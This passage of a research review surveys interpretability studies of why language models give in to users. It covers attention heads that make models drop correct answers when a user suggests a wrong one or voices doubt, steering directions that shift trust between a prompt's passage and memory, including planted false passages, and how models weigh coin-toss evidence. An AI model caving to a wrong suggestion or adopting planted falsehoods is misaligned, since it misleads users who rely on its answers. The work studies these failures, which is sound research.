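| Names a wrong answer to an open question | 0.85 | 8 |
| Names a wrong option after the model's first answer | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes the wrong option without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Asks "Are you sure?" after the first answer | 0.27 | 4 |

Bare doubt, in the last row, is the exception because it includes no alternative answer. The model can still change its answer if something weakens the original one and lets another take its place. Chen and colleagues found attention heads that fit this description. Restoring the heads' earlier outputs brought the original answer back, and probes could decode it from several of them after the user's objection. Chen and colleagues infer from these two results that the heads suppress the original answer. Mistral also relied on largely different heads for bare doubt, but Gemma gave in too rarely to test, with only 12 usable cases.

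The outputs of some of these heads favoured the model's original answer when the user named a wrong option, but worked against it when the user only expressed doubt. Strengthening or weakening these heads in both situations would therefore make the model yield more to one kind of challenge and less to the other. The capitulation directions of Aamir and Bin Adil may also be little help in understanding how a model responds to a suggested answer, because their objections named no alternative.

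Genadi and colleagues noted that the attention heads they linked to capitulation attend to the user's doubt, but where a head attends doesn't establish what it causes. For example, Jain and colleagues found that one head's attention in Gemma-2-9B shifted more than any other's under all three of their sycophantic personas, but the shift had no causal effect on the model's behaviour.

The order of the text also matters. In the main experiment of Sun and colleagues, the passage came before the options, so it could change how the model represented them. When a user objects after seeing an answer, the objection comes after the options and can't change their representations. It has to act through later tokens, for instance by changing the query that determines how the last token attends to the options. Chen and colleagues did find the opinion in the last token's residual stream. A later objection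 must therefore redirect the decision heads by some means other than the routing feature on the options.

### The same heads under four kinds of cue

A cue is text that points to one answer without giving real evidence for it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* compares four kinds: a user's suggestion, a false record of the model's earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example that answers the same question incorrectly. Researchers usually study these as separate biases. Some involve hardly any social pressure, since nobody in the prompt asks for agreement.

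The study restored each head in turn to its output without the cue, then ranked the heads by how many changed answers this reversed. It then restored the top eight together on cases set aside for testing. This reversed 92% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while restoring random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure may be slightly high because the study had also used a fifth of that model's test cases to select the heads.

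Eight heads chosen using all four kinds of cue could be two separate heads for each kind, rather than heads that all four share. To rule this out, the study selected heads using three kinds and tested them on the fourth. These heads reversed between 81% and 98% of the flips in Llama and between 60% and 75% in Gemma. The shared effect is spread over more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, where eight heads reversed only 44% of flips and sixteen reversed 58%.

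The strongest heads in Llama and OLMo-2 are also in the same positions as the decision heads that Sun and colleagues found with persuasive passages. Both studies used the same OLMo-2 model, but they used successive versions of Llama. So an argument for a wrong option and a misleading example both affect heads in the same positions, even if they do so by different routes.

This mechanism is not very sensitive to how trustworthy a cue is. When a user said they knew nothing about the topic and were almost certainly wrong, then named a wrong option, Gemma-2-2B chose that option 71% of the time, compared with 14% without the cue.

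Restoring a head and removing it give different estimates of its importance. In four of the five models tested, removing the most influential single head reduced cue-following by at most one percentage point more than removing a random head did. Other heads can apparently carry the signal when one is missing. Chen and colleagues found that removing one early opinion head in Llama raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the model was given a wrong opinion, so that step may have less redundancy than the later ones. But the studies removed heads in different ways and used different questions, which could also explain the gap.

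The shared heads matter much less outside multiple choice. When Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B answered open trivia questions and a user suggested a wrong answer, restoring the heads reversed 16% of the flips in Gemma and 7% in Llama, while restoring random sets of heads reversed up to 7% and 5%. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 8 out of 10 opinion heads did carry over to trivia questions, but those are early heads that register the user's view. Many of the shared heads instead help to select from a list of options, which a model writing a free-form answer doesn't have. Such a model plausibly registers the user's view in the same way but chooses its answer differently.

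Two-turn challenges gave intermediate results. When a user objected to a correct answer, restoring the shared heads reversed 75% of the retractions in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama. In Llama, the whole effect came from the heads that pass an answer on, with no contribution from those that mostly attend to the suggested letter. This is consistent with the finding that bare doubt enters through different heads, and suggests that it eventually reaches some of the same ones.

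### Does anything set how easily the routing changes?

The routing feature determines which option the model chooses, but it doesn't measure how persuadable the model is. A persuadability variable would have to control how far a given passage moves the routing feature.

The approximation by Sun and colleagues contains one obvious candidate, the number q from the last token, which sets how sharply the head distinguishes between options. Let D be the correct option's lead in the routing feature before any passage, s the strength of the passage, and w the amount by which each unit of strength raises the target's feature. With g = c·q, the approximation gives:

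ln(attention to correct option ÷ attention to target) ≈ g·(D − w·s)

In the earlier notation, the intercept is g·D and the slope is g·w, so doubling g doubles both. If D is 2 and w is 1, attention moves to the target once s exceeds 2, whatever the value of g. By the strict definition, doubling g makes the model twice as persuadable, yet exactly the same passages persuade it. Sun and colleagues found that q was positive on every prompt they tested, but they don't report whether q differed between successful and unsuccessful passages.

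The more useful quantity is w, because lowering it would raise the strength needed to change the model's answer. The value of w depends on how the earlier heads attend to the passage and what they write to the options. Both depend on the model's weights, but they could also vary with the rest of the prompt. If they do, the model could have an internal variable for how persuadable it is.

The closest evidence comes from *Many Biases, One Circuit*, which compares successive training checkpoints of the same model that differ in how much cues change their answers. Giving one checkpoint the other's attention patterns in six middle layers moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level, and answers without a cue stayed correct. Adding one constant vector per layer to the attention queries reproduced about half the difference in Tulu-3-8B, but less than a quarter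 in OLMo-2-7B. A fixed change to a model's activations can therefore alter how strongly it responds to cues, at least in Tulu.

However, those vectors came from comparing two sets of weights, so they show that such a setting could exist but not that a single model changes it from one conversation to the next. In another experiment from the same study, adding one direction to the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, in chat format, raised the share of prompts on which it followed a wrong cue from 18% to 87%. But the pretrained model rarely gives correct answers in that format even without a cue, so the direction may mostly have made it answer like an assistant.

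Jain and colleagues describe a head in Gemma-2-9B as close to a general gate for sycophancy. Under all three personas, the head writes a weaker signal than usual and puts 22 to 23 percentage points more of its attention on the persona description. It therefore responds consistently to being told what character to play, but it would control persuadability only if changing its output altered how much a later challenge moved the answer.

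The direct test would keep the question and the passage fixed and vary an earlier instruction, such as one to stand firm. If the instruction changes w, the same passage should raise the target's routing feature by a different amount, while the correct option's initial lead stays the same. Activation patching could then test whether anything the model computes before the passage causes that difference. None of these studies ran this experiment. For now, the simpler account is that training fixes the strength of each route in the weights, and the model computes its response anew from each prompt.

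## Is there an internal control for trusting the context over memory?

A passage can change a model's answer even when nobody argues for it. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Paris is in England" followed by the question "Where is Paris?" The model learned in training that Paris is in France, so it can answer from the context (England) or from memory (France). Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. It arises when an assistant searches the web or reads a user's documents and finds text that contradicts what it learned in training. Because these conflicts involve less social pressure than a user's objection, they are a good place to look for a general setting that controls how far text moves a model's answers.

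### A switch in one layer

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a passage, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to rely only on it. They scored the models by pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers from memory under the first instruction and from the passage under the second. A model that always follows the passage or always ignores it scores zero.

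Minder and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples of this task. They then ran it on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied the attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. Yet the passage's answer had a low probability in the residual stream until after layer 24. They infer that the earlier layers record which source to use and later layers fetch the answer from it.

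Next, they searched layer 16 for a single direction u that carries this record. They trained u so that replacing an activation's value along it with the value from the other prompt would switch the answer. To use u as a control, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u

Here h is the activation and u has length 1. Setting c to 6 makes the model answer from the context, and setting it to −6 makes it answer from memory. Pair accuracy was 83% with this control and 95% with the written instruction in the prompt. The same direction reached 73% in the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained on the task, and far outperformed written instructions there. In the base model, which has no training in following instructions, it scored 0% unless the prompt included worked examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2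 9B and Mistral 7B.

Llama also seems to use this direction itself. Versions of the model that did better on the task separated the two instructions more widely along u (correlation 0.908). The model therefore writes a value in response to the prompt and reads it a few layers later, roughly like a stored variable.

However, the experiment instructs the model to trust the passage either completely or not at all, and pair accuracy is highest when the model fully obeys. The result therefore doesn't show how far a stronger passage would move the answer at an intermediate setting. The control also worked better when the model could copy its answer from the passage than when it had to reason from a changed premise.

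### Controls built from sparse features

Researchers can also look for a control with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one meaning. Each feature also has its own direction in the residual stream, which researchers can use to steer the model.

*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) introduced SpARE, a method that selects the features whose activity best predicts whether a model will follow the passage, then changes many of them together. SpARE steered the choice between passage and memory most easily in the middle layers. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that most of the selected features had little effect. In Gemma-2-9B,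 some single features worked better than the whole set. They kept only features that many of the others activate, leaving eight in that model.

They tested both methods on questions where the model had originally ignored the passage. The questions came from NQ-Swap and MacNoise, two collections of passages with a false answer in place of the true one. In Gemma, 79.3% of answers on NQ-Swap followed the passage with the smaller set of features, compared with 69.5% with SpARE. On MacNoise, the shares were 75.8% and 43.0%. On NQ-Swap examples without a conflict, SpARE cut accuracy from 100% to 76.8%, while the smaller set cut it only to 99.2%.

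The strongest features made later heads attend more to the answer in the passage. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a few decision heads copy whichever option earlier computation has marked. But these tests counted a success whenever the model adopted the planted false answer, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a model should follow the evidence it retrieves. So the features might make a model follow any passage, whether or not it is credible.

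### A direction learned from the conflicts themselves

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (October 2026), Lou, Hu and colleagues built a control without telling the model which source to use. They gave a model each question twice, once alone and once after a passage with a false answer. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly without the passage, including in four paraphrases, but answered falsely after it. Their direction, v, is the mean activation at the last token of the prompts without a passage minus the mean for the prompts with one.

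They chose the layer where the two averages had the lowest cosine similarity. Adding v there pushes the model towards memory, and subtracting it pushes towards the context. Each pair of figures in the table shows the rate on NQ-Swap before and after steering towards that source.

| Model | Answers from memory | Answers from context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
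| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

A control direction made from a random split of the data changed almost nothing. When steering towards memory, Lou and colleagues' method outperformed all eight earlier methods they tried in three of the four models, though it beat the best by only 1.3 to 2.5 points. In the fourth, Llama, SpARE did better. Minder and colleagues' method was well behind in Gemma, at 58.6%. Lou and colleagues' steering produced a larger gain towards memory than towards the context in every model except Qwen, whereas *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that copying is easier to induce than recall.

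Only one of the two prompts contains a passage, so v might represent the presence of text rather than a conflict. To check this, Lou and colleagues built two more directions, one from passages that agreed with the model's memory and one from irrelevant passages. For each direction, the table shows the percentage-point increase in answers from memory, followed by the increase in answers from the context when the direction is reversed.

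| Question set | Conflicting passage | Agreeing passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 70.6 / 14.8 | 56.7 / 2.7 | 58.1 / 1.5 |
| MacNoise | 27.3 / 17.1 | 20.9 / 3.8 | 15.9 / 6.6 |
| MemoTrap | 17.0 / 27.3 | 4.6 / 20.2 | 8.2 / 17.8 |
| CounterFact | 18.4 / 3.3 | 10.1 / −3.2 | 13.1 / −5.7 |

The direction from conflicting passages always worked best, and Lou and colleagues conclude that it captures more than general sensitivity to context. But the direction from irrelevant passages achieved about half to four fifths of the gain towards memory, and the three directions were similar, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.90. Steering towards memory may therefore work largely by making the model behave as if the passage weren't there. On most question sets, steering towards the context seems to depend more on the conflict.

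### How far does the direction transfer?

Lou and colleagues applied the direction from NQ-Swap to other question sets without refitting it. In Llama, it raised the rate of answers from memory on all four sets in the table above, by 3 to 68 points. Some of these gains may be smaller than they look, because steering also reduced the number of outputs the researchers counted as valid. In a check of several steering strengths, the rate of memory answers on MemoTrap rose from 67.0% to 85.6%, but valid outputs fell from 624 to 465, so the number of memory answers fell slightly, from about 418 to 398. On CounterFact, the rate also rose while the number fell. The large gain on ParaConflict remains when memory answers are compared by number instead of rate.

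Steering towards memory also reduced accuracy when there was no conflicting passage. On questions that the models had always answered correctly, accuracy fell to between 81% and 98%, depending on the question set. If the direction controlled only the choice between context and memory, it should have no effect when memory is the only source.

Lou and colleagues then tried the direction on tasks that require a model to use information in the prompt. The table shows the range of gains across the four models.

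| Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Answering from deliberately false documents (RGB) | 5 to 20 |
| Answering from web search results (CRAG) | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Recalling earlier conversations (three tests) | 1.0 to 17.2 |
| Following rules about format and content (two tests) | 0.4 to 4.3 |

The gains on RGB need careful reading because the test counts the false answer as correct. In one example, steering made a model name Dominic Thiem instead of Andy Murray as the 2013 Wimbledon champion. Most of the other gains were small. In an appendix, Lou and colleagues also attribute the gains to positive coefficients, which by their definition push a model towards memory rather than context. Until they resolve this inconsistency, the results are weak evidence that a preference for context carries over to these tasks.

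### Does it change the slope?

In one experiment, Lou and colleagues varied both the steering and the strength of the challenge, giving Llama-3.1-8B one, two, four or eight contexts supporting the false answer. This allows a rough slope test. The table also lists log-odds, calculated here from the published rates at which the model answered from memory.

| Contexts | Unsteered | Log-odds | Steered towards memory | Log-odds |
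|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7% | −0.68 | 56.8% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 30.5% | −0.82 | 55.2% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 25.4% | −1.08 | 53.6% | 0.14 |
| 8 | 17.1% | −1.58 | 47.9% | −0.08 |

Between one context and eight, the log-odds fell by 0.90 without steering and by 0.36 with it. Taken at face value, steering cut the slope by 60%. If it had only raised the intercept, the rate with eight contexts would have been about 35% instead of 47.9%. This suggests a change in responsiveness more strongly than anything in the experiments on capitulation directions, which used only one strength of objection.

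However, the rates are calculated over a group of questions, and the group's curve can flatten even if the slope for each question stays the same. Suppose there are 100 questions, and let L be the log-odds of the memory answer to a question when there is one context. The model answers from memory whenever L is above zero.

| L with one context, unsteered | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | 17 |
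| 0 to 1 | 17 |
| −1 to 0 | 14 |
| −2 to −1 | 9 |
| Below −2 | 43 |

Suppose that going from one context to eight lowers L by 1 on every question. The number of questions the model answers from memory then falls from 34 to 17. If steering adds 2 to L on every question, the model answers 57 questions from memory with one context and 48 with eight. These numbers match the published rates after rounding, even though steering changes only the intercepts in this example. The fall is smaller after steering because fewer questions lie just above the point where the answer changes.

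Two other results from the same model also count against a simple slope control. If subtracting v made Llama more responsive to context, the rate of context answers should have climbed more steeply as contexts were added. Between one context and eight, the log-odds of a context answer rose by 1.04 without steering and by 0.87 with steering towards the context. Steering in this direction therefore also made the curve slightly flatter.

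Steering towards memory also had a larger effect on harder questions, where memory answers were rarer to begin with. It raised the log-odds by 0.80 on easy questions and by 1.95 on hard ones. Steering may have more effect whenever memory answers are less likely without it, whether because the question is hard or because eight contexts contradict the memory.

Recording the log-odds of both answers to each question, at every number of contexts, would settle whether individual slopes change. The content of the extra contexts would also matter. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) describes studies in which prompts repeat or rephrase a claim without adding evidence. A smaller response to extra contexts would be an improvement if they only repeated a claim, but not if they came from eight independent sources.

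### An instruction, a choice or a standing disposition?

Minder and colleagues trained their direction on explicit instructions, so it may represent the instruction the model received rather than the model's own readiness to trust the context. Setting the direction's value by hand works even when the prompt contains no instruction, but this could be equivalent to giving the model the instruction internally. Minder and colleagues leave open whether the direction affects instruction-following more widely. The objection applies less to Lou and colleagues, who used no such instructions and whose steering only slightly changed performance on rule-following tasks.

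A second possibility is that these directions represent the outcome of a choice between sources. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, studied this kind of choice in a setting where memory had little role. They gave a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model two conflicting documents, then subtracted its average activation when it answered from the first document from its average when it answered from the second. On new questions, the resulting direction identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.994, including when the documents swapped places.

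Steering along this direction raised the share of answers from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction left the share between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where steering changed the source of the answer in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

The signal was clearest while Qwen was writing its answer and much weaker at the end of the prompt. It therefore seems to reflect a decision forming during the answer, and it can't show how easily the next document would sway the model. A different direction in a later layer tracked, before the reply began, whether the model would tell the user that the documents disagreed. Even in a model this small, choosing a source and reporting a conflict are at least partly separate.

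The components involved may not have fixed roles either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments by Li and colleagues in which attention heads that promoted the context and heads that promoted memory could switch roles when the conflict between the two sources changed slightly. A stable disposition to trust the context would have to influence which source the model follows across such changes.

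### Is the control sensitive to reliability?

A model should trust some passages more than others. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes two answers that were faithful to pages a system had retrieved, one of which was a joke in a forum and the other a satirical article. It treats the choice between context and memory as a Bayesian decision, which can be written as:

log-odds that the context is right = ln[π/(1 − π)] + evidence about this case

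Here π is the share of contexts that are right in a particular use. If π falls from 90% to 50%, the first term falls from 2.2 to 0 for every question. An intervention that only shifts the intercept could reasonably make this adjustment, for instance when a developer moves a model from a curated encyclopedia to the open web. But it can't supply the second term, which has to distinguish sound passages from unsound ones. Measuring how much the context and memory disagree doesn't help, because a symmetric measure doesn't show which is right. The susceptibility score has the same limitation.

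Models do respond to stated reliability, and Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, found an internal quantity that contributes to this. Their prompts made the same false claim with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority (as an unverified rumour). Qwen2.5-7B followed the context 90% of the time in the first case and 14% in the second. The researchers computed an authority direction from prompts in which the claim was true, so that the direction could not simply encode a conflict or its outcome. They then exchanged the values along this direction between high- and low-authority versions of the false claims, at eight layers, and measured:

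gap closure = [(rise in low-authority prompts) + (fall in high-authority prompts)] / (original gap)

The rise and fall are changes in how often the model follows the context. Gap closure was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, and about zero for random directions. A complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%, because each group would cross the whole gap, so the average swap transferred about 34%, 28% and 15% of authority's effect. Because the swapped values came from ordinary runs, this is better evidence than steering that the models use the quantity themselves.

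In Qwen and Llama, directions found using one kind of authority cue also steered responses to other kinds, such as a credible source, cited evidence or a consensus. Directions transferred less well between subjects. On questions about what material objects are made of, a direction found using colour questions closed 9% of the gap, while one found using material questions closed 57%. But inserting authority values from the colour questions along the material direction closed 68%. One explanation is that Qwen computes a similar quantity for both subjects but encodes it along different directions.

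Decoding authority was much easier than using it to change the answer. When transferred between questions about states and questions about countries, the directions distinguished high from low authority with an AUROC of at least 0.995, but exchanging values at any single layer barely affected which source the model chose. Shih and colleagues did not try repeated exchanges across layers on those questions, so a combined effect remains possible.

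Authority changes how far a claim moves the answer, so in the notation of intercepts and slopes it could act on the slope for that claim. But this authority is a property of the passage. A persuadable model and a rigid one could both represent a rumour as unreliable and still differ in how much weight they give to a source they represent as reliable.

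## Do models represent how much evidence stands behind a belief?

A control for trusting the context over memory doesn't take into account how much evidence stands behind either one. A coin with an unknown bias shows why that matters. Suppose an observer starts with no preference among the possible biases and then sees k heads in n tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

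One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both lead to a predicted 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss. After one more head, the first prediction rises to 3/5, or 0.60, while the second rises only to 22/43, or 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* calls the current prediction a belief's content. It defines the belief's weight as the number of new observations the prediction is worth. These two beliefs have the same content but weights of 2 and 40.

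A belief's weight, meaning the amount of evidence behind it, is a good reason for being hard to persuade. Given the same new evidence, someone who has seen forty coin tosses should change their estimate less than someone who has seen two. A general persuadability setting would be an additional influence, making a model change its beliefs more or less than their weight warrants. But a stored weight would already be the right kind of quantity, since it would govern how a belief changes without determining what the belief is.

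### Measuring weight

A single prediction can't reveal weight. *BayesBench* (2026), which follows models' predictions over 100 coin tosses, notes that the probability a model gives for the next toss is only the average of its belief about the bias, and that the full distribution can't be recovered from it. *Same Answer, Different Future* therefore measures weight by adding new evidence. Each belief conveys some share of heads, π. The researchers append m new tosses, of which a share κ are heads, and fit:

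new prediction = constant + a·π + S·κ

The slope *a* is what remains of the old belief, and S is how strongly the new tosses count. The weight is:

w = m·a / S

To see why, take an ideal observer whose initial preference is worth w₀ tosses (two, in the formula for p). After n old tosses and m new ones, the observer's prediction is:

new prediction = (constant + n·π + m·κ) / (w₀ + n + m)

So *a* is n/(w₀ + n + m) and S is m/(w₀ + n + m). Dividing *a* by S gives n/m, and multiplying by m gives w = n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 0.78, S is 0.20 and w is 64. Taking a ratio also corrects for models that pull all their probabilities towards 0.5, because this shrinks *a* and S by the same factor.

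### What 64 tosses are worth to a language model

The study covers nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters and sets beliefs in six ways.

| Method | What the model receives | Weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 8 to 64 outcomes in order | Number of outcomes |
| Summary | The number of heads and tails | The stated total |
| Told rate | A source's estimate, with the source's past accuracy | Depends on the source |
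| Instruction | An order to assume a certain probability | Infinite |
| Steering | A record, plus a direction towards more or fewer heads | That of a real record with the same content |
| Transplant | A record of 8, with activations copied from the end of a record of 64 | 64 |

The last two require access to activations, so the researchers tried them only on models they ran themselves, which had up to 32 billion parameters. They measured each belief in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model assigns to heads as the next token in the sequence. The estimate is the model's answer when asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how likely heads is on the next one.

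An ideal observer would give the same number every time, but the models often don't. In Llama-3.1-8B, the continuation followed a record of 64 tosses (slope 0.74) but barely followed a stated rate (0.01). The estimate of heads in 100 tosses followed the stated rate (0.99) but barely followed the record (0.02). This may partly explain why *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that flips in the prompt outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. The paper measured next-token probabilities, which a statement may barely affect. The two readouts agree better in the larger models.

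The next table shows what 64 tosses were worth, measured against 16 new ones. An ideal observer would score 64 in every cell.

| Model | Record, heads in 100 | Summary, heads in 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
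| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 observations when the tosses were presented as a record, and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. Larger models did no better. A fixed correction can't repair the error, because a summary carries more weight than its record in some models and less in others, and in some models the direction depends on the question.

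Some of these averages also combine very different answers. When Qwen3-235B was asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, 74% of its answers after a summary repeated the stated proportion and ignored the new tosses. Most of the rest took the new tosses into account in some way, so the resulting weight of 100 describes neither group.

The researchers also made a more direct comparison, without regression. They paired records and summaries of 64 tosses for which a model gave almost the same next-toss estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. In Qwen3-32B, the two moved equally.

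Layout also affected how closely the models followed new evidence. After a record of 64 tosses, an ideal continuation follows sixteen new tosses with a slope of 0.20. When the new tosses had their own line and heading, the slope was 0.76 for Qwen3.8-27B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the same tosses continued the old line, the slopes fell to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.00. Someone who tested only one layout could therefore have judged the same model gullible or stubborn, depending on which layout they used.

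The question asked can have an equally large effect. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, it kept exactly the rate it had been told, but when asked about the next toss, it treated the same rate as worth 54 observations. Even with no earlier evidence, its estimate of heads in 100 tosses resisted new tosses as if it rested on 887 observations, while its continuation behaved as if it rested on 14. It is hard to attribute both figures to a single fixed level of rigidity.

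### Writing the counts down

The models gave all of these answers without reasoning first. The researchers also let three of them (Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B) reason before answering the next-toss question. These three then counted a record or summary of 64 tosses as 58 to 67 observations. Without reasoning, they had counted records as 17 to 30 observations and summaries as 16 to 107.

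The improvement comes from the reasoning, where the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and computed a proportion from the total. When they miscounted, the answer followed the written number. Qwen3.8-27B's answer matched its own count in 179 of the 183 cases where the miscount changed the answer. The weight therefore seems to come from text the model has just produced, and it takes a lot of text. With a record of 64 and sixteen new tosses, the median response was between about 1,900 and 11,100 tokens, depending on the model.

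Three proprietary models came closer to the ideal. For 64 tosses, Gemini 4 Argon gave both records and summaries weights of 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight of 66. GPT-6 Sol gave records weights of 67 to 72 and summaries 39 to 49. In the same format, Qwen3-235B gave records weights of 16 to 18 and summaries 44 to 103. Claude may have counted the tosses before answering, because its reasoning can't be switched off. The researchers switched off reasoning for the other two proprietary models, though Gemini still used reasoning tokens on 5% of prompts. The strongest current models may therefore not share the open models' failure, but we can't tell from replies alone whether they store a count or compute it just before answering.

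### Can weight be added as a direction?

If a model stored weight along a direction, adding that direction to a short record should make the belief harder to move. To test this in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for records of 8 tosses from the average for records of 64. The direction looked promising because it was almost the same whatever the share of heads (cosines of 0.98 to 0.99). They then added it to records of 8 tosses, at between half and twice its natural size.

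They also copied the residual stream from the end of a long record into the end of a short one, across a band of middle layers. If the model had condensed the long record into a running total by its last few tokens, this should have transferred the total to the short record. The table gives the weight of the short record, measured from the continuation.

| Model | Intervention | Control | With intervention | Real record of 64 |
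|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Add direction | 4.6 | 2.9 to 4.7 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy end of long record | 6.5 | 5.8 to 6.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Add direction | 2.7 | 1.9 to 3.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Copy end of long record | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.1 | 21.3 |

Neither intervention made the model give the short record more weight. The direction may track only which text is longer, in which case it could help distinguish long records from short ones but not change how the model responds to evidence. The test was possible on only two models and covered only linear directions at the last few token positions, so a model could still store the weight of evidence in another form or spread it over many tokens.

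### Re-reading instead of remembering

*Same Answer, Different Future* proposes that the open models keep no count of their evidence. Under this proposal, a model re-estimates the answer from the text each time it responds, and gives the belief whatever weight it recovers from the text. That would explain why wording and layout matter so much, since they affect what the model recovers. It would also explain why written reasoning helps, because it puts the total in the text for the model to read.

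To test whether Llama-3.1-8B stores a running total or re-reads the record, the researchers let it process 64 tosses normally, then prevented all later positions from attending to the first 48. The weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2, somewhat below the 6.6 of an ordinary 16-toss record. The model had processed the last 16 tosses while it could still attend to the first 48, so a running total stored at those positions should have preserved the weight. However, the content weakened almost as much, to 34% of its original slope, compared with 29% for the weight. The experiment supports re-reading in general, but it doesn't show whether the model stores weight separately from content.

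The account's predictions have also had mixed results. Before running the 27- and 32-billion-parameter models, the researchers committed to seven predictions based on the smaller ones. The predictions about what sets a belief's weight, such as the wording of the question, held in five of six cases, while those about the exact pattern held in three of the eight cases that could be tested. Nobody has yet traced the circuit by which attention would re-read the tosses, and all the evidence comes from beliefs about a coin.

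A transformer can re-read because it can attend to every earlier token when it answers. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* that a recurrent network can't do this. It updates a state one token at a time, so it must carry forward whatever later decisions will need. Qwen3.8-27B is a hybrid in which three of every four layers carry such a state. Copying the residual stream at the end of a record would not have transferred the state these layers had built up earlier, so the failed copy is weaker evidence against a running total in Qwen than in Llama.

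### A steered belief with nothing behind it

If models recover the weight of evidence from the text, a belief that researchers insert by steering should be easy to overturn. To test this, the researchers took the average activation for coin-toss records with 75% heads and subtracted the average for records with 25% heads. They then added or subtracted this difference once, at the last 4 or 16 positions of a sixteen-toss record. In Llama-3.1-8B, this moved the continuation about as far as real records with those proportions would have.

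They then added sixteen new tosses and measured how much of the difference survived.

| Model | Steered belief | Real record of sixteen | Steered belief after a neutral passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | at most 12% | 42% | 156% to 166% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% to 24% | 43% | 100% to 107% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34% to 61% | 29% | 59% to 60% |

In the two 8-billion-parameter models, new tosses mostly erased the steered belief. A neutral passage of the same length about a library left it intact or strengthened it, so the evidence rather than the extra text overturned the belief. The models responded to the new tosses as strongly as they had without steering. A steered belief and a real one can therefore produce the same answer but differ greatly in how long they last.

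In Qwen3.8-27B, the steered belief lasted at least as well as the real one. This might be because its recurrent layers can carry an inserted belief forward as if it had come from the tosses. But the model also differs from the other two in size and generation, so one comparison isn't enough to identify the cause.

### When steering stays on

Steering that stays on at every position behaves differently. Bigelow and colleagues, whose persona experiments gave the additive formula introduced earlier, derived it from Bayes' rule. The log-odds of a hypothesis after some evidence are its log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. In their account, steering changes the first part and examples in the prompt change the second. Writing z for the steering strength, so that m can keep its meaning as a number of tosses:

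log-odds = L0 + β·z + γ·N^(1−α)

L0 is the starting point without steering or examples, β is the effect of one unit of steering, and N is the number of examples. Each example adds less than the one before because α is between 0 and 1.

Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives the number of examples at which the model switches:

N* = [−(L0 + β·z) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, for illustration, that L0 is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so that the examples contribute √N.

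| Examples | No steering | Steering adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 (2%) | −2 (12%) |
| 16 | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) |
| 36 | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) |
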